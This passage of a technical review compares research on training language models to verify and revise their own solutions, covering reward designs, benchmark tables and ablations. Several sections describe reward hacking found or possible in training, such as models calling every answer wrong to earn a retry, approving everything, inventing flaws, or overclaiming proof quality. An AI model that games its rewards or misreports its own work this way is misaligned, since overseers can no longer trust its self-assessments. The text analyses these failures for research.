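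The PAG paper compares PAG with its own version of SCoRe, because no official SCoRe code was available. Each cell gives the accuracy of the first and final answers, averaged over 32 runs. The scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama3-8B are from MATH-500, and those for Qwen2.5-7B are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 → 52.4 | 28.7 → 26.6 | 32.7 → 32.8 |
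| One attempt only | 61.6 → 62.4 | 32.4 → 32.4 | 34.7 → 35.5 |
| Ordinary two-turn training | 62.1 → 64.0 | 33.3 → 35.4 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| SCoRe | 61.9 → 63.9 | 32.0 → 35.2 | 34.8 → 37.4 |
| PAG | 62.2 → 65.2 | 35.1 → 36.7 | 36.3 → 38.3 |

PAG had the best final accuracy for all three models, but only the smallest model gained more from revision under PAG than under SCoRe. With Llama3-8B, revision added 1.6 points under PAG and 3.2 under SCoRe, but PAG still had higher final accuracy because its first answers were better.

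Ordinary two-turn training did almost as well as SCoRe here, even though the model changed its answers less and less often. A second attempt can still help after this kind of collapse if the few remaining changes are good ones. The result also casts some doubt on how much SCoRe's extra stage adds. Jiang and colleagues used α = 1 for SCoRe as well, but found no improvement with 5 or 10.

The trained models were much better at finding mistakes than at fixing them. After PAG training, Qwen2.5-1.5B flagged 65.8 percent of its wrong answers on MATH-500 and 8.8 percent of its right ones. That is about 25 wrong answers and five or six right ones per 100 problems, but revision produced a net gain of only three right answers. The model can't have corrected more than about a third of the wrong answers it flagged, even if it spoiled every right answer it flagged.

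Further experiments show how easily the rewards can distort the checks. When the check received credit for the second attempt, the model called every answer wrong, because that verdict always gave it another chance to earn a reward. When only the last output earned a reward, the model called every answer right, which made the check its last output, and that check was accurate whenever the model had solved the problem. When the model had to revise regardless of the verdict, it soon stopped changing its answers. Jiang and colleagues avoided these outcomes by rewarding every output separately and having the model revise only after a "wrong" verdict.

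The progress bonus mattered little by comparison. Final accuracy was 64.7 percent without the bonus and 64.4 percent with it. Using the bonus and also normalizing the advantages of attempts and checks separately raised accuracy to 65.2 percent.

### Practicing on failed attempts

SCoRe and PAG train on a first attempt and its revision as one sequence, whereas Correction-Oriented Policy Optimization (CIPO), from *Learning from Failures* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026), trains on them separately. CIPO starts with standard GRPO, then puts some of the model's attempts into new prompts. Each new prompt includes the original problem, a candidate solution marked "correctness unknown", and an instruction for the model to write its own solution. The model trains on the original and new prompts in the same update.

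A few design choices keep the model from simply distrusting every candidate:

- At first, about 30 percent of the candidates are right. The share rises if the model starts to spoil too many of them.
- Most candidates come from problems that the model solves between three and six times out of eight.
- A right solution earns 1 and a wrong one 0, but a wrong solution after a right candidate earns −1.

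CIPO gives the same reward for correcting a wrong candidate as for keeping a right one, so it has no equivalent of SCoRe's 11-to-2 ratio. It also grades the original attempt separately, which leaves the model no incentive to get that attempt wrong deliberately.

Qwen3-4B averaged 64.4 percent on six mathematics benchmarks after training with CIPO, compared with 46.8 before training and 59.8 with GRPO. CIPO generates twice as many solutions per step as GRPO, so a fairer comparison is GRPO with 16 attempts per problem instead of eight, which reached 61.1. These tests used ordinary single attempts, so practice at correcting solutions also made the model better at writing them.

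On the mathematics part of CriticBench, which tests judging and correcting separately, CIPO raised correction accuracy from 67.6 to 75.4 percent, while GRPO reached 70.7. Accuracy in judging solutions was 94.0 percent with CIPO and 93.9 with GRPO. The extra practice therefore improved correction but barely changed judging, whereas PAG mainly affected judging. Correction also improved on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, but not on commonsense questions.

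Ren and colleagues found that the penalty for changing correct candidates into wrong ones was the most important part of CIPO. Without it, average accuracy fell to 57.4 percent, below GRPO without any correction practice. But removing any one of the other parts also lowered accuracy to between 60.2 and 61.0 percent, no better than GRPO with 16 attempts. Either CIPO works only with all its parts, or scores vary by several points between training runs.

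### Preferring a corrected step

All of these methods correct whole solutions, but *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains models to correct a single step before they continue. Its method, SFS-DPO, uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of texts and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

In the first stage, both texts continue the same correct beginning, and the model learns to prefer a right next step to a wrong one. In the second stage, the wrong step is already part of the context. Here is an invented pair for the problem of counting the numbers up to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5:

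> Context: There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. That makes 53 numbers.
>
> Preferred: The previous step is incorrect. The 6 multiples of 15 appear twice, so there are 53 − 6 = 47 numbers.
>
> Rejected: So the answer is 53.

The second stage uses 8,416 such pairs. A variant called SFS-DPO-R inserts GPT-4o's explanation of the error before the corrected step. The paper describes the method as reinforcement learning, but the pairs come from an existing data set and stay the same for every model. Training therefore doesn't adapt to the model's own mistakes, and in SCoRe's experiments this led to distribution shift.

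SFS-DPO raised accuracy only slightly, by an average of 1.1 points on MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K across seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Much of this came from the first stage, training on step preferences, which by itself raised the average of the reported scores by 0.9 and 0.3 points. Learning to correct added the other 0.2 points on MATH and 0.4 on GSM8K. With GPT-4o's explanations, learning to correct added about half a point on each.

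Correction training also didn't work without the first stage. A model gains little from noticing a wrong step if it often can't produce the right one. One version of Qwen2-7B scored 53.9 percent on MATH before training, 53.1 after the correction stage alone, and 55.6 after both stages.

The paper also compares SFS-DPO with S2R on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. SFS-DPO scored 51.0 percent on MATH and S2R scored 48.7 percent, which was below the untrained model's 50.4 percent. SFS-DPO scored higher than S2R even though its error recall was only 33.2 percent, compared with 54.6 percent for S2R. The paper concludes that SFS-DPO corrects more selectively, citing its "self-correction rate" of 28.8 percent, compared with 46.5 percent for S2R. It discusses this rate as the frequency of corrections, but defines it as the share of solutions with a correction that end in the right answer. If the definition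 is accurate, S2R's corrections succeeded more often.

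## Rewarding the model for judging its own answers

In PAG, a verdict of "wrong" gave the model another attempt, and under one reward scheme the model learned to call every answer wrong. A simpler design makes judging a separate task. The model sees a problem and one of its own answers, decides whether the answer is right, and gets a reward if its verdict is accurate. No second attempt follows, so the model has no reason to call a right answer wrong to get one. But this training doesn't teach the model to revise its answers. Any improvement in its solutions would come only from using the same parameters for solving and judging.

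### From graded answers to check rewards

Suppose the problem is again to count the whole numbers up to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. One round of training goes like this:

1. The model samples eight solutions. Six end in 47 and two in 53.
2. The grading program compares them with the answer key and labels six right and two wrong.
3. A new prompt shows the model the problem and one of the solutions, without the label, and asks whether the solution is correct. The model writes several separate checks, each ending in a verdict.
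4. A verdict that matches the label earns a check reward of 1, and any other verdict earns 0.

The labels require no extra work, because ordinary RLVR already grades the solutions. But the method needs an answer key, so it doesn't apply directly to proofs.

The solutions the model judges should come from a recent version of itself. RISE, the method in *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), has the model judge solutions it has just written. When Liu and colleagues instead used solutions from a finished model that had trained only on solving, problem-solving accuracy stayed about the same, but the verdicts became much less accurate. In *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) keep a buffer of solutions and discard any that are more than 60 training steps old.

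### Balancing right and wrong answers

A model that solves 90 percent of its problems can earn an average check reward of 0.9 by approving everything. GRPO compares each verdict only with other verdicts on the same solution, but this doesn't remove the incentive. For example, if the model approves any solution seven times out of eight, each approval of a right solution gets an advantage of +0.38 and the one rejection gets −2.65. For a wrong solution, the signs are reversed. When half the solutions are right, these updates cancel out, and the model can improve only by telling right solutions from wrong ones. But most updates make approval more likely when nine in ten solutions are right.

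Chen and colleagues therefore select their training examples. At each step, the model produces eight solutions to each of 128 problems, or 1,024 in total, and they keep 128 of these solutions. They discard malformed or overlong solutions, as well as all solutions to problems that the model got wrong every time, because they consider those problems too hard to be informative. From the rest, they draw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, spread over many problems.

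Zhang and colleagues change the reward instead. If c of a problem's eight solutions are right, approving a right one earns 2(8 − c)/8 and rejecting a wrong one earns 2c/8. With six right and two wrong, these rewards are 0.5 and 1.5, so approving all eight solutions earns the same total as rejecting all eight, which is 3. Their 7-billion-parameter model's verdicts were clearly more accurate with this reward than with a plain reward of 0 or 1, and the benefit was smaller at 1.5 billion parameters.

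It is hard to say why the method worked. GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, and all verdicts on one solution share the same multiplier, so the multiplier cancels. One remaining difference is that verdicts receive no reward when a problem's solutions are all right or all wrong, so the model doesn't learn to check answers from those problems.

The habit of approving everything does appear in practice. In *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its solution and verdict in a single output, which earns one combined reward:

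| Solution | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "Correct" | 1 |
| Right | "Incorrect" | 0.5 |
| Wrong | "Incorrect" | 0.25 |
| Wrong | "Correct" | 0 |

Early in training, the model called nearly all its answers correct, and its check reward still rose because its answers were getting better. Pan and colleagues call this "free-riding" and report that the model began to identify its mistakes only when its solving accuracy leveled off. The reward favors calling a solution correct whenever its probability p of being right is above one third, because "correct" receives p on average and "incorrect" receives 0.25 + 0.25p. The model still has no incentive to fail on purpose, since any right answer receives more reward than any wrong one.

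### Training only on checks

To test whether judging and solving improve each other, Chen and colleagues trained some copies of instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on check rewards alone and others on solving alone, each for 1,000 steps. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size | Accuracy, solving only | Accuracy, checking only | Tokens, solving only | Tokens, checking only |
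|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The check-only models earned no reward for solving problems during this training, yet on average they solved about as many as the others and used 24 to 74 percent fewer tokens. The 7B check-only model did worse than the solve-only model on the 2025 AIME (11.7 percent versus 18.1) and the AMC (59.7 versus 65.3), but better on MATH-500 (74.7 versus 70.9) and the 2024 AIME (19.4 versus 16.3). The 3B check-only model also did worse on the AMC and the 2025 AIME.

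This comparison leaves out the untrained models, which Liu and colleagues tested on five of the six benchmarks. The three untrained models averaged 15.5, 29.8 and 41.2 percent. On the same five benchmarks, Chen and colleagues' solving-only models averaged 24.0, 32.6 and 43.1 percent, and their checking-only models averaged 25.7, 34.1 and 43.8 percent. The two teams used different sampling settings, so the differences between trained and untrained models are approximate. They suggest that training on checks improves solving, but also that solving-only training achieved little at 7B, which made it easy for checking-only training to match.

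One likely reason for the improvement is that rewarding accurate verdicts partly rewards accurate solutions, since S2R found that models often check an answer by solving the problem again. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that checking gives the model a deeper understanding of a problem's logical structure.

Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter traces to better-timed checks and fewer pointless ones. But solving-only training may have made traces longer, in which case checking-only training merely avoided the increase. The comparison doesn't include trace lengths before training, which would show whether this happened.

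The evidence in the other direction, from solving to checking, is mixed. Chen and colleagues had the models judge solutions written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| Model size | Before training | After solving only | After checking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The paper concludes that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to verify answers. That holds for the two smaller models, but in the 7B model, training on solving produced most of the improvement in verification that training on verifying did.

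### Combining the two tasks

Developers can mix solving and checking in every training step, train on checking first, or alternate between the two. Chen and colleagues tried all three, training each version for 1,000 steps. The version that started with checking spent 400 steps on checking, then 600 on solving.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
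| Checking only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Both in every step | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| Checking, then solving | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Alternating | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

Alternating was the best combination at every model size. It beat solving-only training by 0.9 to 2.5 points, though at 3B checking alone did just as well. It also avoided most of the loss on the 2025 AIME, where the 7B model scored 17.7 percent. Each result comes from a single training run.

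Other groups mixed solving and checking in every training step and mostly found small gains in solving. RISE uses PPO and adds 128 checking prompts to each batch of 1,024 problems. GRPO-Verif, from *From Solving to Verifying* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), has the model judge every solution once and weights the checking part of the loss at 0.2. The benchmarks differ between methods, so the averages below are comparable only within a row.

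| Method | Starting model | Solving only | Solving and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.0 | 24.4 |
| RISE | Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5 | 33.5 |
| RISE | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7 | 42.9 |
| GRPO-Verif | Qwen2.5-3B | 38.4 | 38.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.0 | 43.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.9 | 56.6 |

The only gain above about one point is for the distilled model, which already wrote long chains of thought before this training.

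There is little evidence on how heavily to weight checking. Wang and colleagues set out to study this but report results for only one weight. In RISE, the verdicts kept improving as the number of checking prompts increased from 12.5 to 100 percent of the number of problems. Solving accuracy rose, dipped slightly and rose again over the same range.

FABSVer saves time by producing the solution and verdict together. It needed 51 to 71 percent of RISE's GPU hours, and its average solving scores were 26.6, 33.9 and 44.1 percent for the three model sizes, each slightly higher than RISE's. Pan and colleagues took RISE's scores from the earlier paper, and their own training differed in other ways. They limited how far the model could drift by using a fixed reference copy, which they replaced with the current model every four passes through the data. Without these replacements, FABSVer's solving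 scores were lower than RISE's at 3B and 7B.

### Verdicts compared with blanket approval

All these papers report large improvements in judging, but most measure judging by overall accuracy, which depends heavily on how many answers are right. The table compares the accuracy of RISE's verdicts on the model's own answers with the best accuracy from giving every answer the same verdict. The last column is an upper limit, because RISE also has a separate label for answers in the wrong format.

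| Model and test | Right answers | Accurate verdicts | Best constant verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, solving only, MATH-500 | 55.3% | 54.1% | 55.3% |
| 1.5B, RISE, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 75.9% | 54.6% |
| 1.5B, RISE, AIME 2024 | 2.9% | 85.0% | 97.1% |
| 7B, solving only, MATH-500 | 74.5% | 75.9% | 74.5% |
| 7B, RISE, MATH-500 | 74.8% | 83.8% | 74.8% |
| 7B, RISE, AIME 2024 | 12.5% | 75.0% | 87.5% |

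Models trained only to solve problems judged answers about as accurately as if they had approved every one. Models trained with RISE were clearly more accurate than that on MATH-500. On the AIME, where Liu and colleagues report some of the largest gains, rejecting every answer could have scored higher than RISE did. A high score there shows that the model no longer approves everything, but not that it can recognize the few correct answers.

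The same comparison helps explain why the GRPO-Verif results appear to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues. Wang and colleagues report that plain GRPO raised verdict accuracy from 16.2 to 32.9 percent, which suggests that practice at solving does teach checking. But solving accuracy also rose, from 28.1 to 38.4 percent, and a model that tends to approve its answers will give more accurate verdicts as those answers improve. Adding check rewards raised verdict accuracy to 37.1 percent, still no better than approving every answer. Nearly all of that gain came from the 40 AMC problems, where the model judged six more answers correctly.

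Zhang and colleagues' 7B model judged 87.2 percent of its MATH-500 solutions correctly, compared with 85.2 percent for GPT-4o on the same solutions. About 84 percent of the 7B model's answers on this benchmark were right, so approving every solution would have scored almost as high. None of these papers uses error recall and the false alarm rate as its main measures.

### Checks inside ordinary reasoning

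Judging a finished solution on request is different from noticing a mistake while solving a problem. Liu and colleagues looked for a connection between the two by searching ordinary solutions for words such as "verify" and "recheck". After RISE training, the share of solutions containing such words rose by about one percentage point at 3B and 7B, and hardly at all at 1.5B. When solutions contained these words, RISE models were right more often than models trained only to solve problems, by 1.7 to 6.5 points. This is weak evidence of a connection, because the two kinds of model may use the words on different problems, and an answer that was right after a check may have been right before it.

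The example in the RISE paper has this weakness. The task is to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 whose digits are all 0 or 2. The solving-only model answers 222 and checks only that it is divisible by 2 and 3, although a multiple of 30 must also end in 0. The RISE model answers 2220 and checks that it is divisible by 10 and 3. This check is better, but the answer was already right before the check began.

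Chen and colleagues ran a more direct test. They collected Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 turn them into partial solutions containing mistakes, and asked models to continue them. The checking-only model reached the right answer considerably more often than the untrained model or the solving-only model, which barely improved on the untrained one. The checking-only and solving-only models had similar accuracy on ordinary problems, so better problem solving is unlikely to explain the difference. This is the best evidence in these studies that practice at judging answers carries over to reasoning in progress, though the mistakes were planted and not the model's own.

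### Learning where the error is

An answer key can show that a solution is wrong, but not where it goes wrong. A model has particular trouble locating its own mistakes, because recognizing a bad step may take the same insight it lacked when it wrote the step. Wu and Raghunathan give the example of a sequence that starts with the integers from 1 to 2,020, after which each term is the average of the previous 2,020 terms. The task is to find the limit, rounded down. Qwen3-8B took the plain average of the first 2,020 terms, answered 1,010, and then approved this answer as a checker. The correct answer is 1,347, because the later starting terms enter more of the averages and so have more weight in the limit.

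Judging a solution is easier with a correct one to compare it to than without one. Wu and Raghunathan's method, self-trained verification (STV), uses this by giving the same model two roles. The teacher is given the problem, the attempted solution and a reference solution, while the student is given only the problem and the attempt. The student writes a verdict with feedback, and training moves the student's token probabilities toward the teacher's. STV also includes a reward for accurate verdicts. After training, the model can check solutions without a reference.

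Wu and Raghunathan tested STV with Qwen3-8B over up to 20 rounds of checking and revision. They used hard mathematics problems that the model had solved at least once in 32 attempts but less than 20 percent of the time. Final accuracy on these was 27.4 percent with the STV checker and 20.6 percent with an untrained one. Training the checker only on verdict rewards helped slightly. Supervised fine-tuning on feedback written by the teacher didn't help, which they attribute to the feedback being off-policy. On hard science questions, accuracy was 42.4 percent with STV and 11.4 percent with an untrained checker.

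To measure the value of the feedback separately from the verdicts, they replaced all verdicts with correct ones from the answer key. On the hard mathematics problems, feedback from the untrained checker added 5.2 points over just saying that the solution appeared to be incorrect, and STV's feedback added another 3.2. A trained checker can still reach the right verdict for a poor reason. In one sample, it criticizes a solution for calculating an elapsed time of 140 hours, then gives the correct time as 140 hours.

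Wu and Raghunathan then trained the solving model inside this loop, with a reward for the final answer. They started from a model that had stopped improving under ordinary RLVR. Its accuracy without a checker rose from 36.7 to 47.7 percent on the hard problems, while further ordinary RLVR didn't improve it. Most of this improvement didn't depend on STV. Over all mathematics test problems, accuracy without a checker rose from 23.7 to 29.8 percent when the model received its own untrained feedback during training, and to 31.2 percent with STV feedback. STV made more difference when the checker was also available at test time. Accuracy after 20 rounds was then 43.3 percent with STV and 39.4 percent without it.

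### Using verdicts to weight a vote

Verdicts can also help choose among several answers. Zhang and colleagues sample 16 solutions and have the model check each one. They use the probability of the word "Yes" at the end of the check as a score s. Each solution then adds 1 + αs votes to its answer, where α sets how much the checks count.

Suppose nine solutions end in 53, with an average score of 0.2, and seven end in 47, the right answer, with an average score of 0.9. In an ordinary vote, 53 wins. With α = 1, the weighted totals are 9 × 1.2 = 10.8 for 53 and 7 × 1.9 = 13.3 for 47, so 47 wins.

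Weighting the votes raised the 7B model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 48.3 to 49.2 percent and the distilled 1.5B model's from 62.9 to 66.4 percent. Each check used 24 percent as many tokens as a solution for the 7B model and 35 percent as many for the 1.5B model, so a fair comparison would use about 20 to 22 solutions for the ordinary vote instead of 16.

The larger gain, 3.4 points, is also puzzling because the checks can break ties between answers but never overturn a lead when there are only 16 solutions. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.1 for the 1.5B model, so each solution counts for at most 1.1 votes. An answer with seven solutions can then get at most 7.7 votes, less than the 8 guaranteed to an answer with eight. The gain must come from ties or from some other difference in how the votes were counted.

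Chen and colleagues' results suggest that weighting votes by a model's own verdicts helps only if the model has been trained to check answers. When their 1.5B model was trained only to check, adding its verdicts to a vote over 32 solutions per problem raised its score by 1.2 points on MATH-500 and 1.4 on OlympiadBench. When the model was trained only to solve problems, adding verdicts lowered its MATH-500 score by 1.2 points and barely changed its OlympiadBench score.

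Majority voting doesn't work for tasks such as programming, where correct programs rarely have the same text. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that scoring solutions one at a time is also unreliable there, because the model has no fixed scale and gives high scores to plausible mistakes. They instead have the model rate two solutions at once, each from 1 to 10. Comparisons with a larger difference between the ratings get more weight, and later comparisons concentrate on solutions with similar results so far. This method selected a correct solution up to 10 percent more often than separate scoring. Singh and colleagues also trained a model to solve problems and compare pairs at the same time. With selection at test time, it gained 7 to 9 percent over both standard reinforcement learning and joint training to solve problems and judge solutions one at a time.

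### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A stated probability is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict, which doesn't distinguish slight doubt from near certainty. With a probability, a developer can decide how much doubt should trigger a second look. But the probability has to be calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70 percent confidence are right about 70 percent of the time.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to state its confidence q after each answer. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

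reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. Suppose the model has an answer that is right 60 percent of the time:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. The average reward is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

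The Brier score alone would not have this second property, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. The same problem returns if the formula uses the logarithmic score, another common measure, instead of the Brier score. An answer with an even chance of being right then gets an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. The deliberately wrong answer gets a higher average reward than any answer with less than about a 65 percent chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with other proper scoring rules, which reward honest probabilities, as long as their penalties are bounded.

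Qwen2.5-7B was trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the necessary paragraphs removed. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.37 after ordinary RLVR and 0.03 with the new reward. Accuracy was 63.0 percent with ordinary RLVR and 62.1 percent with the new reward. On mathematics, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy.

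Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always states 60 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Damani and colleagues therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.67. A separate model trained to predict whether answers were right reached 0.78, as did a version of the method that began with a short round of SFT on examples of uncertainty analysis. But that version was less accurate on other subjects, scoring 43.8 percent compared with 50.9 percent without the SFT.

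The reward contributed much more to calibration than the written reasoning about uncertainty. On HotpotQA, when the trained model stated its confidence without first analyzing its doubts, its calibration error rose only to 0.09, and its output shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the ordinary RLVR model to analyze its doubts in writing reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

On six data sets outside the training task, the HotpotQA model's calibration error averaged 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary RLVR. The model was still overconfident on these sets, and it sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 100 percent.

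## Training self-checks where there is no answer key

The rewards for self-checks in the previous section all came from an answer key. A proof has no final answer to look up, a new program often has no tests yet, and whether a reply broke a rule can't be looked up in a list of reference answers. To train self-checks on these tasks, developers need another way to tell a good check from a bad one.

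### Grading proofs and the flaws found in them

DeepSeekMath-V2 is a DeepSeek-AI model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language and scores its own work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that models trained on final answers often reach them by faulty reasoning, and approve proofs that contain obvious errors.

DeepSeek first trained a verifier, which reads a problem and a proof, lists the flaws it finds and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0. For training data, DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from a contest mathematics website, had one of its earlier models write and refine proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. If the verifier's output had the right format, its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its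 score and the mathematicians' score.

This reward does not depend on which flaws the verifier lists. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the mathematicians scored it 0. A verifier that misses this error, objects to a valid step instead, and also scores the proof 0 would earn the full reward.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained another grader, the meta-verifier, which reads the verifier's analysis and judges whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Mathematicians supplied the training scores for this grader too. The verifier's reward then became a product:

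reward = format × accuracy of the score × quality of the analysis

The verifier now loses its reward if it invents a flaw, even if its score is right. On proofs held out from training, the average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed just as accurate. The meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured this improvement, so some of the rise may only mean that the verifier learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

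The generator, the model that writes the proofs, came next. Its reward was at first just the verifier's score. But when Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same output, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. So they made the self-assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (self-assessment score)

The proof score comes from the verifier. The self-assessment score is 1 minus the distance between the generator's own score and the verifier's, multiplied by the quality of the generator's analysis. If the analysis is sound, the rewards are:

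| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator claims 1 | Generator claims 0.5 | Generator claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 (half right) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 (fatally flawed) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

An honest self-assessment earns the highest reward in every row. The generator also can't gain by writing a bad proof that is easy to assess, because a correct proof earns at least 0.76 even with a worthless analysis, while a half-right proof earns at most 0.62.

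The formula works less well when the generator is unsure. Suppose a proof has a 60 percent chance of being correct and a 40 percent chance of being fatally flawed. Claiming a score of 1 gives an average accuracy of 0.6, claiming 0.5 gives 0.5, and claiming 0 gives 0.4. If the analysis is equally good in each case, the generator does best by claiming a perfect proof. Under the Brier score, which Damani and colleagues used to train calibrated confidence, it would do best by reporting 60 percent.

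### Labeling new proofs without mathematicians

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and mathematicians needed more time to find them. Shao and colleagues replaced their labels with an automatic procedure:

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a new proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier gives several opinions, and the majority decides whether the flaw is real.
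3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis contains a confirmed flaw, the proof gets 1. The developers discard the remaining proofs or send them to mathematicians.

The procedure relies on more analyses being more likely to catch a real flaw, and on a reported flaw being easier to confirm than to find. It supplied all the new labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that these labels agreed well with expert judgment but give no figures. The obvious danger is a flaw that every analysis misses, because the proof then gets a score of 1 and the next verifier learns to accept that kind of mistake.

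### Competition results and what came after

For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues ran the finished model as both generator and verifier. It wrote 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 analyses. Mathematicians graded the results:

| Competition | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 83.3% | 5 of 6 |
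| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 73.8% | 4 of 6, plus partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduates) | 118 of 120 points | 11 of 12, plus one with minor errors |

The best human score on that Putnam was 90. When the model failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its own proof, which is what the self-assessment reward was meant to teach. But Shao and colleagues don't report a model trained without that reward, so the results don't show how much it contributed. The search used an enormous amount of computation.

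In a test that used less compute, the model revised each proof until it gave the proof a perfect score or had made eight attempts. On 31 problems from the 2024 olympiad shortlist, average proof quality rose as the model was allowed more attempts. The proof that the model scored highest among 32 was much better than the average one. The model's own verifier graded these proofs, so the results are weaker evidence than the competition scores.

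By July 2026, math competitions no longer fully showed the limits of the leading models, according to *AdvancedMathBench*, which tests models on proof problems from university courses and doctoral exams. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, scored 64.5 percent on the undergraduate problems and 48.9 percent on the doctoral ones. The test did not include newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Its results on checking proofs confirm that invented or incomplete reasons are a problem. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3 percent of invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55.1 percent with an explanation that matched the experts' well enough. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with inadequate explanations. Claude Opus 4.8 had the familiar bias toward approval, accepting 96.4 percent of valid proofs and rejecting only 37.9 percent of invalid ones.

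The team behind the benchmark also trained a verifier with a reward for its reasons. Its design differs from DeepSeek's in a few useful ways:

- The second grader compares each analysis with an expert's written analysis of the same proof, so it doesn't have to decide unaided whether a flaw is real. It agreed with human assessments 96.7 percent of the time.
- The experts read the whole proof and separate fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. The earliest mistake is often trivial, so marking only that one can miss the mistake that matters.
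- Most of the roughly 2,000 expert-labeled proofs contained errors, which could have taught the verifier to reject everything. The team added about 1,200 repaired proofs as valid examples.
- The finished verifier checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight checks do.

This verifier reached a balanced score of 82.1 on held-out proofs, well above GPT-5.5. That score covers only the verdicts, and the benchmark's results show that scoring verdicts alone overstates performance.

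Formal proofs avoid much of this difficulty because a proof assistant such as Lean can check them. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, a system that writes formal proofs, also solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses Lean to train a model on problems without reference answers. The method takes the most common answer among the model's own solutions and rewards it if a formal proof confirms it.

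Using Lean to check proofs moves the difficulty to translating each problem into a formal statement. In *JURY-RL*, one model writes up to eight formal versions of a problem, another checks whether they match the original and selects one, and a third tries up to 16 times to prove it. Lean verifies only the statement it receives, so a mistranslation could still reward a wrong answer. A right answer also stays unconfirmed if all 16 attempts fail.

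### Programs that come with their own tests

Running a program reveals little about whether it is correct unless the expected output is known. *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write the missing tests itself. The model writes a program, then test cases that each pair an input with an expected output. A Python interpreter runs the program on these inputs and reports which outputs differ from the expected ones. The model uses the report to revise both the program and the tests, and repeats the process until it has a solution or runs out of turns.

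ReVeal removes the need for existing tests only after training. During training, each of the 11,151 problems comes with hidden tests and a reference program known to pass them. These determine three rewards:

- The whole trace earns 1 point for correct formatting (or loses 1 for bad formatting), plus up to 5 points for the share of hidden tests that the last program passes.
- The first program also earns its own pass rate. Each later program earns the change in pass rate since the previous one.
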